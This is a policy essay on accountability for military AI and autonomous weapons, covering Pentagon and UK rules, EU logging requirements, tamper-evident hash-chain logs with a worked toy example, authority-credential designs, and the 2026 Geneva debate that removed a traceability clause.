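A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego sent Hegseth a letter warning about the risks of a hasty rewrite. Gallego (2026) asked about any changes that would shorten testing or limit human judgement over the use of force. According to his office, one of his six questions was how the new directive would prevent autonomous systems from attacking American troops. He asked for answers by 26 June.

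It is unclear whether Hegseth met the September deadline. Unless he has replaced the 2023 text, its duties still apply. He has also proposed a new command that would complicate those duties. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the Pentagon wants the command to start operating by October 2027, with powers like those of a military service. Directive 3000.09 makes the services responsible for designing and testing weapons, and combatant commanders responsible for using them properly. If one command did both, an investigator might deal with fewer offices, but the people who tested a weapon could answer to the commander who wanted to use it.

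The Pentagon's rules for AI-assisted software development show that it can require detailed records. Under rules that took effect on 8 September, developers must record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, and a person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. These rules help trace a fault in the code, but they do not require a record of which model later recommended a building for attack.

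Hegseth's September memo on counter-drone weapons requires anyone who rejects a request to use one to sign an explanation, and officials must record delays they cannot quickly resolve, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported that he issued a corrected version in November. The signed explanation makes it easy to blame an official for refusing. If approvals do not require similar reasons, an official who refuses out of caution takes a greater personal risk than one who approves carelessly.

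### What audits and parliaments have found

Outsiders know little about whether the senior review of American weapons works. According to a 2019 Congressional Research Service report cited by Human Rights Watch, no weapon was known to have gone through it. When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any had, a Pentagon official said he could not comment on individual systems. Congress has since required annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notice of changes to the directive. These requirements give lawmakers a way to check the process, though the public may not see the results.

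Audits have found weaknesses in the Pentagon's basic records and security. In 2020 its inspector general reported that military organisations and contractors developing AI did not consistently review their networks for unusual activity. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon lacked a full plan to inventory its AI activities. Neither audit tested whether investigators could reconstruct an attack, but an office will struggle to preserve logs from AI systems it does not know it has.

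A House of Lords committee on AI in weapons concluded in its 2023 report, *Proceed with Caution*, that the government's "aspiration has not lived up to reality". The UK Government replied in its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024), and the Ministry of Defence published JSP 936 that November.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the first progress report on the new rules, came from the officials responsible for them. It reported that every major defence organisation had appointed its senior officer, according to the UK Defence Journal. The appointments meet one clear requirement, but they do not show whether the officers have stopped a risky project or whether units keep usable records. The ministry's toolkit for assessing ethical risk was not public in mid-2025, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page accompanying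 a related research project, so outsiders could not check how projects reached their risk ratings.

Continued monitoring is another weak point, because JSP 936 requires staff to check an AI system's performance at "an appropriate rate" without setting a minimum. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* notes that a system can test well and still fail six months into operational use. A yearly statement of assurance might not reveal such a failure until long after it had affected decisions.

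### The logging rule for civilian AI in Europe

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a more concrete rule for civilian systems. Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, Article 12 will require high-risk AI to allow "automatic recording of events" throughout its life. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the log must include when each use started and ended, the database consulted, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. An investigator could answer many questions with a similar record for Lavender or the Gospel. But the Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its minimum retention period, generally six months, would also be too short for many military inquiries. The Israeli military, for example, took more than 28 months to announce its legal decision on the World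 Central Kitchen strike.

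## How a tamper-evident log for weapons and decision-support systems would work

A log kept for years helps an investigator only if she can tell whether the armed force that holds it has changed it. The force could make any changes detectable by immediately giving outsiders a copy of every record, but no armed force would agree to that, because the records reveal how it finds and attacks targets.

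In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed that a military force keep its records secret and give an outside body only a short code computed from each one. If somebody later questioned a strike, the force would hand over the record and the outside body would check it against the code.

### The glass box

The two physicists wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts that campaigns for limits on military robots. They wanted a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons but allow remotely controlled ones. Such a treaty is hard to enforce because a remotely controlled drone with good sensors may need only new software to attack by itself. Inspectors could hardly prove that a drone has no hidden autonomous option, and states would find the search far too intrusive. Gubrud and Altmann therefore suggested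 checking, after a suspicious attack, whether a person had controlled it:

1. The operator and the commander carry physical keys containing their identity codes, and the weapon does not work without them.
2. The control station stores the pictures the operator sees, his commands, and a video of his hands on the controls.
3. When he orders the weapon to fire, the system sets aside the data from just before the order, including his choice of target. The state keeps this engagement record.
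4. A device at the control station computes a code from the record and stores it with the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because, unlike a black box, its hardware and software would be public.
5. The station sends the code and time to a second glass box on the weapon. This box also notes when the weapon fires and computes a code from the weapon's own data.
6. Inspectors from a treaty body visit periodically, check the boxes and copy the codes.
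7. If there is enough evidence of an illegal autonomous attack, the treaty body asks the state for the engagement record and compares it with the code.

The box on the weapon guards against a staged order, because a command given after the weapon fired cannot have caused the shot. The arrival of the station's code also shows that the weapon and the station were in contact.

Gubrud and Altmann argued in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that such measures, together with routine inspections and national intelligence, should be enough to deter cheating. This assumes that states admit inspectors and produce a record when asked. Refusing would look suspicious, but no one could tell from the code alone what happened.

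The design is also better at proving that a person gave an order than at showing why the order was wrong. Suppose software had ranked the yard with the grain lorries as a launcher site and an officer had approved the strike. The engagement record would confirm that a human was in control, but it might not go back far enough to include the ranking. A log for decision support has to start when the target is nominated and link many records.

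### Hash functions, signatures and time stamps

The code that the glass box computes is a hash, often called a fingerprint. A hash function turns a file of any length into a code of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 64-character code whether the file is one line of text or an hour of video. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the hash to the file or to find another file that matches it.

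Anyone can compute a hash, so it does not identify who made a record. A digital signature ties the record to a private key, which the signer uses to sign it, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if the record or the signature changes. A valid signature proves that somebody used the private key, but an officer could have lent his key to a colleague or left it in the machine. Gubrud and Altmann's video of the operator's hands is meant to strengthen the link to a particular person.

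The time on a record can also be falsified, because whoever controls a computer can set its clock back. To guard against this, a trusted time-stamping service receives only the record's hash, not the record itself, then adds the time and signs the two together. The stamp proves that the record existed by that time, though it could be older.

### A strike in eight records

To link records into a chain, the log computes each fingerprint from the previous fingerprint and the new record:

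h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ record i)

Here H is the hash function, h(i) is the fingerprint after record i, and ‖ means joining two pieces end to end. The chain begins with a fixed value, h(0). Each fingerprint depends on the one before it, so changing an early record changes every later fingerprint.

A real hash is too long to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy version. Computers store all text as numbers, and here each record is a three-digit number. The toy function multiplies the previous fingerprint by 37, adds the new record's number and keeps the last three digits. If the starting value is 123 and the first two records are 214 and 571, the first fingerprint is 765 (37 × 123 + 214 = 4,765) and the second is 876 (37 × 765 + 571 = 28,876).

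| Record | Number | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 09:02 Software nominates the yard as a launcher site | 214 | 765 | 765 |
| 2. 09:05 Screen shows the analyst the yard, ranked first of 40 | 571 | 876 | 876 |
| 3. 09:11 Analyst notes "could be farm lorries" | 346, changed to 858 | 758 | **270** |
| 4. 09:20 Legal adviser clears the target | 729 | 775 | **719** |
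| 5. 09:31 Officer opens the file | 118 | 793 | **721** |
| 6. 09:32 Officer approves the strike | 905 | 246 | **582** |
| 7. 09:40 Pilot receives the order | 462 | 564 | **996** |
| 8. 09:52 Pilot releases the weapon | 637 | 505 | **489** |

At 10:00 the unit deposits the last fingerprint, 505, with an outside body. That night, after learning who was in the yard, somebody replaces the analyst's note with "no civilian vehicles seen". The new text has the number 858, so the third fingerprint becomes 270 and the last one becomes 489. When the investigator recomputes the chain from the records the unit gives her, she gets 489 instead of the deposited 505, so she knows someone has changed the log.

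She does not yet know which record changed, because the outside body holds only the final fingerprint. If the unit had deposited a fingerprint after every record, she could trace the first mismatch to the analyst's note. She would still need another copy of the note to recover its original wording.

A forger could easily cheat the toy function by adding 16 to the last record's number, which would make the chain end in 505 again. With SHA-256, nobody knows how to find a convincing false record that would restore the chain's final value.

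The outside deposit is necessary even with a good hash function. Without it, someone who deleted records 7 and 8 would leave a shorter but valid chain ending in 246, and someone who could rewrite the whole file could recompute every fingerprint. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a working log its authors built, which chains its records with SHA-256, and says an auditor can recompute the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or shortened it. That claim is too strong for a chain without an outside deposit. The paper suggests adding signatures and outside time stamps as stronger options, but a log that a suspect holds needs some protection of this kind.

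### What a valid chain can still hide

An intact chain can contain false records. If the list of old launch sites was wrong at 09:02, the log preserves the error. A perfect log of the Minab strike would have preserved the outdated classification of the school without flagging it as wrong. Sealing a soldier's embellished report proves only that he wrote it at the time.

The chain also cannot reveal events that nobody recorded. If the analyst had raised his doubt by telephone, record 3 would not exist and the fingerprints would still match. The reports that flight 655 was descending went out on a voice circuit that the Vincennes did not tape. Numbering the records makes a deleted entry easier to spot, but it does not reveal a conversation that was never logged.

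Finally, anyone with access to the log can rewrite it before the deposit. Between 09:11 and 10:00, somebody could have changed the analyst's note, recomputed the chain and deposited 489 as the genuine value. More frequent deposits leave less time for this. Gubrud and Altmann's glass box nearly removes that time by computing the hash at the moment of the order, but the box still has to accept whatever data the control station sends. Inspectors who check the box would also have to check that nobody can feed it staged pictures.

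Independent recorders, such as the box on the weapon, make forgery harder because the forger has to change all of them consistently. If the pilot's aircraft keeps its own log, the time it received the order should match record 7.

### What each kind of system should record

The usefulness of a tamper-evident log depends on what it records. The table uses the two versions of the lorry strike, one with an autonomous munition and one with decision-support software.

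| System | What to record | Question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Mode, and every change of mode | Did the munition or an operator choose the lorries? |
| Autonomous weapon | Sensor data before and during the attack | Did the rolled tarpaulins look like launch tubes? |
| Autonomous weapon | Software version and target profile | Had anyone tested this version on farm vehicles? |
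| Autonomous weapon | Limits of time and area | Was the yard inside the area the commander had set? |
| Autonomous weapon | Abort commands sent and received | Did anyone try to stop the attack, and did the command arrive? |
| Decision support | Data sources and the date of each | How old was the list of launch sites? |
| Decision support | Model version and settings | Which program produced the ranking? |
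| Decision support | Prompts, including instructions the user does not see | What did the analyst ask, and what had the developers added? |
| Decision support | Full ranking, with scores | How close was the yard to being left off the list? |
| Decision support | What the screen displayed, and for how long | Could the officer see the analyst's doubt? |
| Decision support | Changes, rejections and overrides | Did someone move the yard up the list by hand? |

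For a language model, the log should include the prompt, or written request, because slightly different wording may change the answer. Ojewale and colleagues also want the log to include the settings that control how varied the answers are, the documents or tools the model can consult, and the filters on its output. Since the same request can produce different answers, the log should include the answer the user received.

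To protect privacy, the demonstration software stores only hashes of each request and answer, with an optional short preview. This would not be enough for targeting. A hash could confirm that a text handed over later is genuine, but if nobody kept the text, an investigator would learn only that an exchange took place.

Ojewale and colleagues treat people's decisions as separate records. An approval records who gave it, the reasons and any conditions. A waiver does the same for a skipped safeguard and can have an expiry date. In the lorry case, three offices each thought that another had tested the software on farm vehicles, so none of them would have filed a waiver. But a rule could require a named approval of the test results before anyone puts the software into use, so the missing approval would show up before the strike instead of during the investigation.

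### Recording who had authority

A logged approval is useful only if the investigator can tell whether whoever gave it had the authority to do so. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check this automatically. Its design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), is mainly for AI agents that act for companies and governments, but the paper also applies it to defence.

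In AULA, a delegated credential is a digital statement of what a person or system may do on someone else's behalf. Nobody can pass on more authority than they have. If S(k) is the set of actions allowed at level k, then S(k+1) must lie within S(k), which Blycha and colleagues call the "permission ceiling". Applied to the munition that hit the lorries, the credentials might look like this:

| Holder | Targets | Area | Time |
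|---|---|---|---|
| Brigade commander | Launchers and radars | Whole district | 06:00–18:00 |
| Battalion commander | Launchers | Northern farmland | 08:00–12:00 |
| Operator | Launchers | Four square kilometres of it | 09:00–10:00 |
| Munition | Launchers | The same four square kilometres | 09:10–09:50 |

If the operator tried to add radars, the software would refer the request to a more senior person for a decision, and any approval would go into the log under that person's name. The log keeps the entry for each credential after the munition has detonated, so an investigator could still trace the munition's authority back to the brigade commander.

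Software called a "legal interlock" checks each action against the credential and the orders behind it before the system acts. It can allow the action, refuse it or refer it to a person. For each check, the log records the version of the orders, the result and a hash of the input. The architecture also records the Accountable Officer, whom Australian defence policy requires for each function that uses AI. For some kinds of attack, the system can require separate approvals, such as from a commander and a legal officer, each held on a different device so that one person cannot supply both.

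These checks would probably not have saved the drivers and loaders. The interlock can easily test whether the yard is inside the permitted area and the attack is within the permitted time. But it relies on the recognition software to identify launchers, and that software had already labelled the lorries as launchers. A munition with a credential for launchers would therefore have been allowed to attack. Blycha and colleagues accept that the commander and the legal officer must still judge whether a target is military and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive.

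The credentials would still make it much easier to find out who accepted the risk. An investigator could see in the log who authorised an attack on anything labelled a launcher within four square kilometres of farmland, and would then want to know what that person understood about the software's mistakes.

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, suggests how a force could prepare for that question. She compares the commander to a patient who specifies in an advance care directive which treatment to give if he can no longer decide. Under an "advance control directive", commanders and experts would study an autonomous system in training, trials and simulations, then decide before a mission what it may do. They could slow down the simulation of a very fast weapon to consider each decision, and speed up the simulation of an undersea vehicle that rarely acts.

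Devitt offers a way to develop such directives but does not specify their legal limits. The method helps investigators if the force keeps the simulation results with the directive, which might otherwise show only that the commander signed it. A commander who had watched the munition confuse lorries with launchers in a simulation could not later claim he was unaware of the risk.

### How far anyone has tested these designs

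AULA controls what a system may do at the moment it acts. Ojewale and colleagues' audit trail for language models records a model's history from its training data through testing and approval to daily use, but does not block anything by itself. An investigator would need something like AULA to find out who had authorised the munition's search area, and the longer development history to find out why the software had never been given examples of farm vehicles.

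| | Glass boxes | AULA | Audit trail for language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Prove that a person ordered the attack | Check and record authority before each action | Record a model's development, approval and use |
| Outside safeguard | Treaty body holds the hashes | Independent registry and the records of other parties | Optional signatures, time stamps or neutral record-keeper |
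| Testing | None published with the proposal | Simulations under way, results pending | Working demonstration, no field trial |

Sauer (2013), in *ICRAC Working Paper Series launched*, called the glass-box proposal a "first conceptual sketch", and its inventors described it similarly. They gave no circuit design or cost and reported no trial.

The AULA simulations, run on a supercomputer, compare the harm that AI agents cause with and without the architecture. Blycha and colleagues say the architecture would prevent certain failures, but they call this a design claim that still needs a formal specification and an analysis of possible attacks, including forged or suppressed records and collusion between participants. Their one detailed military example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone, and they leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. Even good simulation results would therefore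 be weak evidence of how the architecture would work on a munition flying through jamming.

Ojewale and colleagues have made the most practical progress. Their open-source software records training runs, requests to a running model and human approvals in one chained file, and a short program recomputes the chain to check it. This shows that programmers can add such a log to common tools with little extra code. But their two cases, a bank's mortgage assistant and a hospital's note-writing tool, are invented. Nobody has yet shown that the log helps investigators reach better conclusions or changes how users behave.

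### Lost munitions and jammed links

A loitering munition usually destroys its own memory when it detonates, which was part of the evidence problem in Libya, so Gubrud and Altmann's box on the weapon works much better for a drone that returns to base. Their paper does not discuss munitions that destroy themselves.

The best response is to record as much as possible before launch. The mode, software version, target profile, search area, time limit and launch order all exist by then, and the force can deposit a hash of them before the munition leaves. If the munition is lost, the only records lost with it are those of what it detected and did in flight. Just before it dives, the munition could also transmit a small picture of its target and the label it has assigned. But an enemy might jam the signal or use it to locate the munition, so a force would have good reasons to switch off transmission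 on some missions.

A weapon could also carry a crash-proof memory, but this would add weight and cost to a weapon meant to be cheap. The enemy may also recover the memory. Encrypting the data would protect military secrets but prevent the victims' investigators from reading it. The force could deposit the decryption key with a neutral body, but this would require far more trust than depositing a hash.

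Jamming causes less trouble for a drone that comes back. In AULA's rescue example, the drone carries its orders on a dedicated chip, checks each manoeuvre without contacting headquarters, and sends the records of these checks once the link returns. Its authority runs out at the limits set in the mission plan, even if nobody can reach it. This is a military disadvantage when the commander would have extended the mission, because the drone must still stop when its time limit expires. Commanders also lose some control, because an order to stop cannot take effect until the link is back.

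With glass boxes, a jammed link could make a lawful attack look suspicious. If the link fails just after the operator gives the order, the weapon may fire without receiving the station's code. The station's box would still have recorded the order before the shot, so the missing code would not prove that the weapon acted on its own.

### Storage

The hashes take almost no space. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so a million of them fit into 32 megabytes. Video takes far more. One drone camera recording at five megabits a second produces about 18 gigabytes in eight hours, which is how long the Kabul strike cell followed the white Corolla. That is manageable for one strike, but 1,000 drones filming for eight hours every day would produce more than six million gigabytes a year.

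The force could keep all the data from strikes and compress the rest. Devitt suggests that an autonomous vessel's logbook could condense long uneventful periods and highlight changes, such as a failed sensor or an unfamiliar object. Condensing the log also makes it easier to read. Ojewale and colleagues expect a busy system could generate millions of records, which people could search only with software that summarises them and flags anomalies.

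Deciding what counts as uneventful is risky, because a mistake can look routine when it happens. A summary of the weeks before the lorry strike might leave out the farmers who loaded grain in the yard each morning. If the force deletes a recording, investigators can use the hash to prove that it existed, but not to recover it. It would be safer to keep the original data for every place on a target list, including places the force decided not to attack.

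### Opening the record without revealing secrets

The treaty body's database would contain hashes of long video recordings and the time of every order to fire. Gubrud and Altmann argue that someone who stole it would find only "strings of gibberish". That is true of the hashes, but an enemy could learn from the times how often a unit attacked and at what hours. The periodic inspections help by delaying the deposits until the information is old. A chained log could do better by depositing one hash every hour, whether or not anything had happened. The deposit times would then reveal nothing, and a missing deposit would be obvious.

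Short records need extra protection because an outsider could guess that one reads "approved, 09:32", compute the hash of that text and see whether it matches. To prevent this, the system adds a long random number, called a salt, to each record before hashing it, and reveals the salt only with the record. AULA uses salted hashes in its most private setting. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents the system from detecting suspicious patterns that appear only in the content.

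An investigator may also need to check one record without seeing the others. With the basic chaining rule, she would need every record from the disputed one onwards to recompute the final value. A small change avoids this:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ H(record i))

The chain now links the hashes of the records instead of the records themselves. The unit can give the investigator the analyst's note and only the hashes of the other seven records. She hashes the note, combines the eight hashes in order and compares the result with the deposited value. If the two match, the note is the one the unit sealed. She learns nothing about the drone's camera or the pilot's route from the other hashes.

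A state could release only the records that help its case. For example, it might disclose that the legal adviser gave clearance but withhold the fact that the analyst had doubts. The investigator would see that other records existed and where they came in the sequence, so she could ask for a particular one, but she could not force the state to release it.

Someone therefore needs the right to demand records. Gubrud and Altmann give this role to a treaty body, which does not exist. Within a country, an inspector general or a court could hold the deposits and have the legal power to open the full records behind them. This would be easier to set up than an international body and would help in cases such as Minab, where the public is still waiting for the Pentagon's findings. It would help a foreign victim much less if the government chose to keep the result secret.

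### Data that the supplier holds

A private company often keeps part of the record, such as the training data, old versions of the software and the history of updates. The dispute over Palantir's part in the Minab strike shows why an armed force might need this material. A company may refuse to share it because it contains trade secrets or another customer's data.

Ojewale and colleagues propose that the company publish a signed pointer containing a record's location and identification number. The company adds a few harmless details, such as the model version and the file's hash. An investigator can later check that the company has produced the right file, even if the armed force never held a copy. The pointer is worthless if the company has deleted the file or cannot be made to open it, so the contract must set a retention period and a right of access in advance.

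AULA also compares the system in use with the version that the legal reviewers approved. An armed force that hosts the model on its own computers can hash the file and detect even a tiny change. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the force has to rely on the supplier's assurance that nothing has changed, unless an outside inspector checks those computers.

### Models that a log cannot explain

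Even a complete and genuine log may not explain why the software ranked the yard first. Ojewale and colleagues concede that an audit trail can establish the order of events but not that one caused another. The problem is worse when several programs work together. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) calls it "highly challenging" to make such combinations transparent, because people need to understand both the individual programs and how they interact. This admission is more credible because HENSOLDT makes military sensors and has a commercial interest in showing that users can trust AI.

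Its white paper describes an imagined submarine whose software cannot classify a boat as military or civilian. A heat map, which highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced the result, shows that the software treated a harpoon as evidence of a military vessel, so the crew can recognise the boat as a fishing boat. A similar display might have drawn the officer's attention to the tarpaulins on the lorries. But heat maps only approximate what a model does, and an investigator would need to know whether the officer had one on his screen.

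Investigators can also use the log to run experiments. If the force has kept the software version, its settings and the original pictures, investigators can repeat the ranking, then edit the tarpaulins out of the picture and see whether the score falls. If the model's answers vary between identical runs, they can repeat the test many times and compare the averages. The results would be strong evidence about the cause of the error, even if nobody could explain how the model works internally.

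Testing the software cannot show why the officer approved the strike a minute after opening a file that contained the analyst's doubt. The investigator still has to ask him, but she can check his answer against a record that he could not have changed after the deposit.

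## Traceability in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, 2019–2026

A treaty could oblige armed forces to keep tamper-evident records and show them to outside investigators. States are most likely to negotiate one in Geneva, where they have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the CCW, a convention whose protocols restrict particular weapons such as mines. The convention's Group of Governmental Experts works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. In September 2026 the group adopted a list of possible elements for an agreement on autonomous weapons. The draft still contained a traceability clause the day before the final session, but Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted text has none.

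### From the 2019 principles to the December 2025 draft

In 2019 the CCW's member states endorsed eleven guiding principles, which Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reproduces in part. One requires humans to remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. Another requires accountability for developing, deploying and using new weapons, including by operating them within "a responsible chain of human command and control". The principles contain nothing on records, investigations or traceability, and do not bind states as a treaty would.

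The group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, later compiled a "rolling text", which he revised after each round of talks. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), was much more specific than the principles (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems). It contained these clauses:

- **Chain of command** States should operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command and control, in which a human assesses the legal obligations.
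- **Human judgement** Using the weapons lawfully requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission.
- **Accountability** States must ensure that individuals are accountable for the use of these weapons.
- **Investigation** States must have effective internal mechanisms to investigate, report and act on incidents that may involve violations of IHL.

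Bo and colleagues complained in 2022 that states had never explained what a responsible chain of command consists of. The December draft addressed a small part of this by calling for a human legal assessment and for training everyone in the chain, but it did not specify who has final responsibility or where each person's role ends. It also contained no duty to keep records, so a state could have set up an investigation mechanism and still fielded munitions that logged nothing.

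Earlier versions of the text mentioned predictability, reliability and traceability. According to Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, participants in an online consultation in January 2026 noticed that these terms were missing. In March, Stop Killer Robots asked for them back, along with explainability. The Chair restored all four concepts in time for the draft report that UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists as circulated on 7 July.

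### What the clause would have required

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) describes paragraph 39(c) of that draft as requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how autonomous weapons operate. The Chair then suggested stricter wording that removed the word "adequate" and made clear that a weapon's effects, not just its operation, had to be predictable. The clause became paragraph 40(c) in his version.

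States debated it on 2 September. Their arguments appear in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript that is not an official record. Pakistan's delegate, who gave the fullest defence, argued that a commander can judge whether an attack will be lawful only if she can anticipate what the weapon will do and it behaves consistently. He said that after the attack, nobody can investigate effectively or hold individuals accountable unless the weapon is traceable and explainable. He called these four concepts the "load-bearing connection" between human control and accountability.

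In the case of the grain lorries, predictability and reliability would have let the commander know before launch how the munition was likely to respond to farm vehicles. The investigator would have needed traceability and explainability to find out why it attacked the lorries.

The clause listed properties a weapon should have but did not specify a log, a retention period or a right of access for outsiders. It would still have been useful, because it is hard to call a munition traceable if it records nothing.

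### Why states objected

States raised several different objections on 2 September, and some of them wanted to change the clause, not remove it.

| State | What it wanted | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | A definition of the terms before agreeing to mention them | Their meaning and practical use were unclear |
| United States | A clause on testing that kept only reliability | IHL contains no abstract duty to understand a weapon |
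| India | Predictable and reliable, but not traceable and explainable as drafted | These are not IHL terms, and their consequences for weapon design are unknown |
| United Arab Emirates | No absolute technical requirements | No agreed technical or legal definitions exist |
| Türkiye | "Adequately" before predictable and reliable | Nobody can guarantee the behaviour of a complex system |
| France | "Adequately" before predictable, explainable and traceable | Total explainability may be impossible or unnecessary |
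| United Kingdom | "Explainability" in place of "traceable" | The two ideas overlap, and "traceable" invites misunderstanding |

The British delegate explained the misunderstanding in the afternoon debate, recorded in a second United Nations transcript. She said that in technical use, traceability generally means reconstructing a system's life cycle, its data and the logic behind its outputs, and does not usually mean tracing a weapon back to an accountable person. Pakistan and Brazil, however, defended the word because they thought it necessary for accountability. Russia's complaint about unclear terms therefore had some basis. But the group could have solved the problem by defining traceability to cover both data and people, and Russia said it was willing to work on definitions.

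Australia and Singapore joined France in asking for a qualifier such as "adequately". The qualifier was reasonable for software that learns from data, but it would have left each state to decide how much traceability was adequate. Mexico and Peru supported the concepts, and Ireland wanted to keep them so that "our successors can carry them forward".

The American objection is harder to answer by redrafting. The United States objected to other states turning traceability into something that looked like law, although traceability is one of the Pentagon's own ethical principles for AI. IHL has no general rule that a weapon must be traceable, and the United States would accept some of the terms only if the text tied them to existing rules on attacks.

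The ICRC and Ireland replied that the CCW exists partly to add to general IHL. They pointed to its Amended Protocol II on mines, which restates general rules and adds restrictions specific to mines, including technical requirements for their design. The protocol's Article 9 is an even closer precedent, because it requires parties to record and keep information about their minefields. These records are meant to protect civilians and help clear the mines, not to find out who was at fault. But the United States, Russia, India and Türkiye have joined the protocol, so they have already accepted a duty to record where they used a weapon.

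Türkiye also questioned the clause on individual accountability. Its delegate said it was legally unsettled who bears criminal responsibility when a system selects and attacks a target without human intervention, and asked for "should" in place of "must". The Chair answered that this difficulty was why the text included traceability. Traceability does help establish the facts, because good records can show who launched a munition and what that person knew, but it cannot resolve whether recklessness is enough for a war crime, which is part of what Türkiye called unsettled.

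### The clause on investigations

States also objected to the clause on investigations. Russia wanted to delete it as interference in states' internal affairs. The United States said the clause misstated the law by turning good practice into an obligation, and proposed using "should" instead. Türkiye thought requiring "effective internal mechanisms" began to dictate how states organise their institutions, and offered "appropriate" as a compromise. India accepted the principle but did not think it came from existing IHL.

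Pakistan replied that the word "internal" left every state free to choose its own forum and procedure, and that customary law already imposes a duty to investigate credible allegations of serious violations. Ukraine agreed that the duty was customary and said it did not fall exclusively within a state's internal jurisdiction.

Russia's objection is the weakest of these, because the clause gave outsiders no role. In August the Chair had narrowed the text to make clear that a state would examine only its own use of autonomous weapons. An inquiry like Fogarty's into the Vincennes, in which a command investigated its own forces, would have satisfied the clause. A secret report like the one on Minab might also have satisfied it, because it required "reporting" without specifying to whom. The clause would not have covered an honest mistake that clearly broke no law, which the Pentagon's rules on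 civilian harm do cover.

### What the adopted report left out

On Thursday 3 September the Chair circulated a revised draft. According to that day's United Nations transcript, he kept the disputed concepts but added an explanation of what they required. He cut the investigation clause to what he considered essential, so that it would not interfere in internal matters. Switzerland called the text a minimum for moving forward, and Brazil said further dilution would be "untenable". Russia and the United States welcomed the draft but wanted more changes, and the United States stressed legal accuracy.

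The group was still negotiating on Friday evening, when the Chair suggested that it "stop the clock", a diplomatic device for finishing after a deadline. The report is therefore dated 4 September, although Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th.

According to Human Rights Watch, the final report affirms that human control and judgement are necessary to comply with the law, but drops the draft's references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethical considerations, and design and development. The report also refers only to IHL, where the draft referred to international law in general.

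| Subject | 2019 principles | December 2025 draft | Drafts of July and August 2026 | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of command | Responsible human chain | Same, plus a human legal assessment and training | Kept | Human Rights Watch reports no cut |
| Human judgement | Humans remain responsible for decisions on use | Judgement and control suited to the context | Kept, with specific measures | Kept, but tied only to IHL |
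| Record-keeping | None | None | Only what traceability implies | That implied duty disappears |
| Investigation | None | Effective internal mechanisms | Kept, for a state's own use of weapons | Human Rights Watch reports no cut; the Chair had shortened the clause on 3 September |
| Traceability | None | None | Included | Removed |

Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. Both had criticised the traceability clause in open session, but the final bargaining took place after the Chair suspended the formal meeting, so the public transcripts do not show who insisted on removing the clause or what anyone received in return.

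The loss matters more in practice than in law. The clause was part of a list of possible elements and would not have bound anyone, but the next negotiators will start from a text without the word, and any state that wants it back will have to win the argument again. The Chair's reversal between December and July shows that this is possible.

Removing the references to design and development also affects accountability, because people who choose training images or skip a test act long before any attack. The 2019 principles, which still stand, explicitly call for accountability in developing weapons as well as in using them, but the newer, more detailed text is narrower on this point. During the debate, IHLYI, a civil-society group, asked states to clarify how they would oversee the software companies and data suppliers that help build these weapons, and states are now further from answering.

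Leaving out other branches of international law could affect bereaved families, because human rights courts have required states to investigate some deaths independently and involve the relatives, while international humanitarian law is much less specific about how an inquiry should work.

### Existing law or new rules

The Philippines' delegate described two camps among the delegations, one that considers IHL sufficient for autonomous weapons and another that wants further guardrails. Russia and the United States are among the states that oppose a new binding treaty because they think existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report published by Al-Monitor (2026). In May 2025 the United States argued that "human judgement and control" was a new term and not a requirement of IHL (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*).

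There are good reasons for caution, since the rules on attacks apply whatever weapon a soldier uses, and a vague new term could lead states to read the same duty differently. National rules can also be more detailed than anything 128 states will agree on. But the American, British and Australian texts do not require logs for individual targets either, so they do not fill the gap that the traceability clause addressed.

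Türkiye joined the consensus subject to conditions that it read out on the last day, according to a United Nations transcript. It said the report created no new legal obligations, should not become the basis for a binding treaty, and should not be read as requiring anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. The last condition would protect software records like those of STM, the Turkish maker of the Kargu-2. Those records could have helped the UN experts in Libya.

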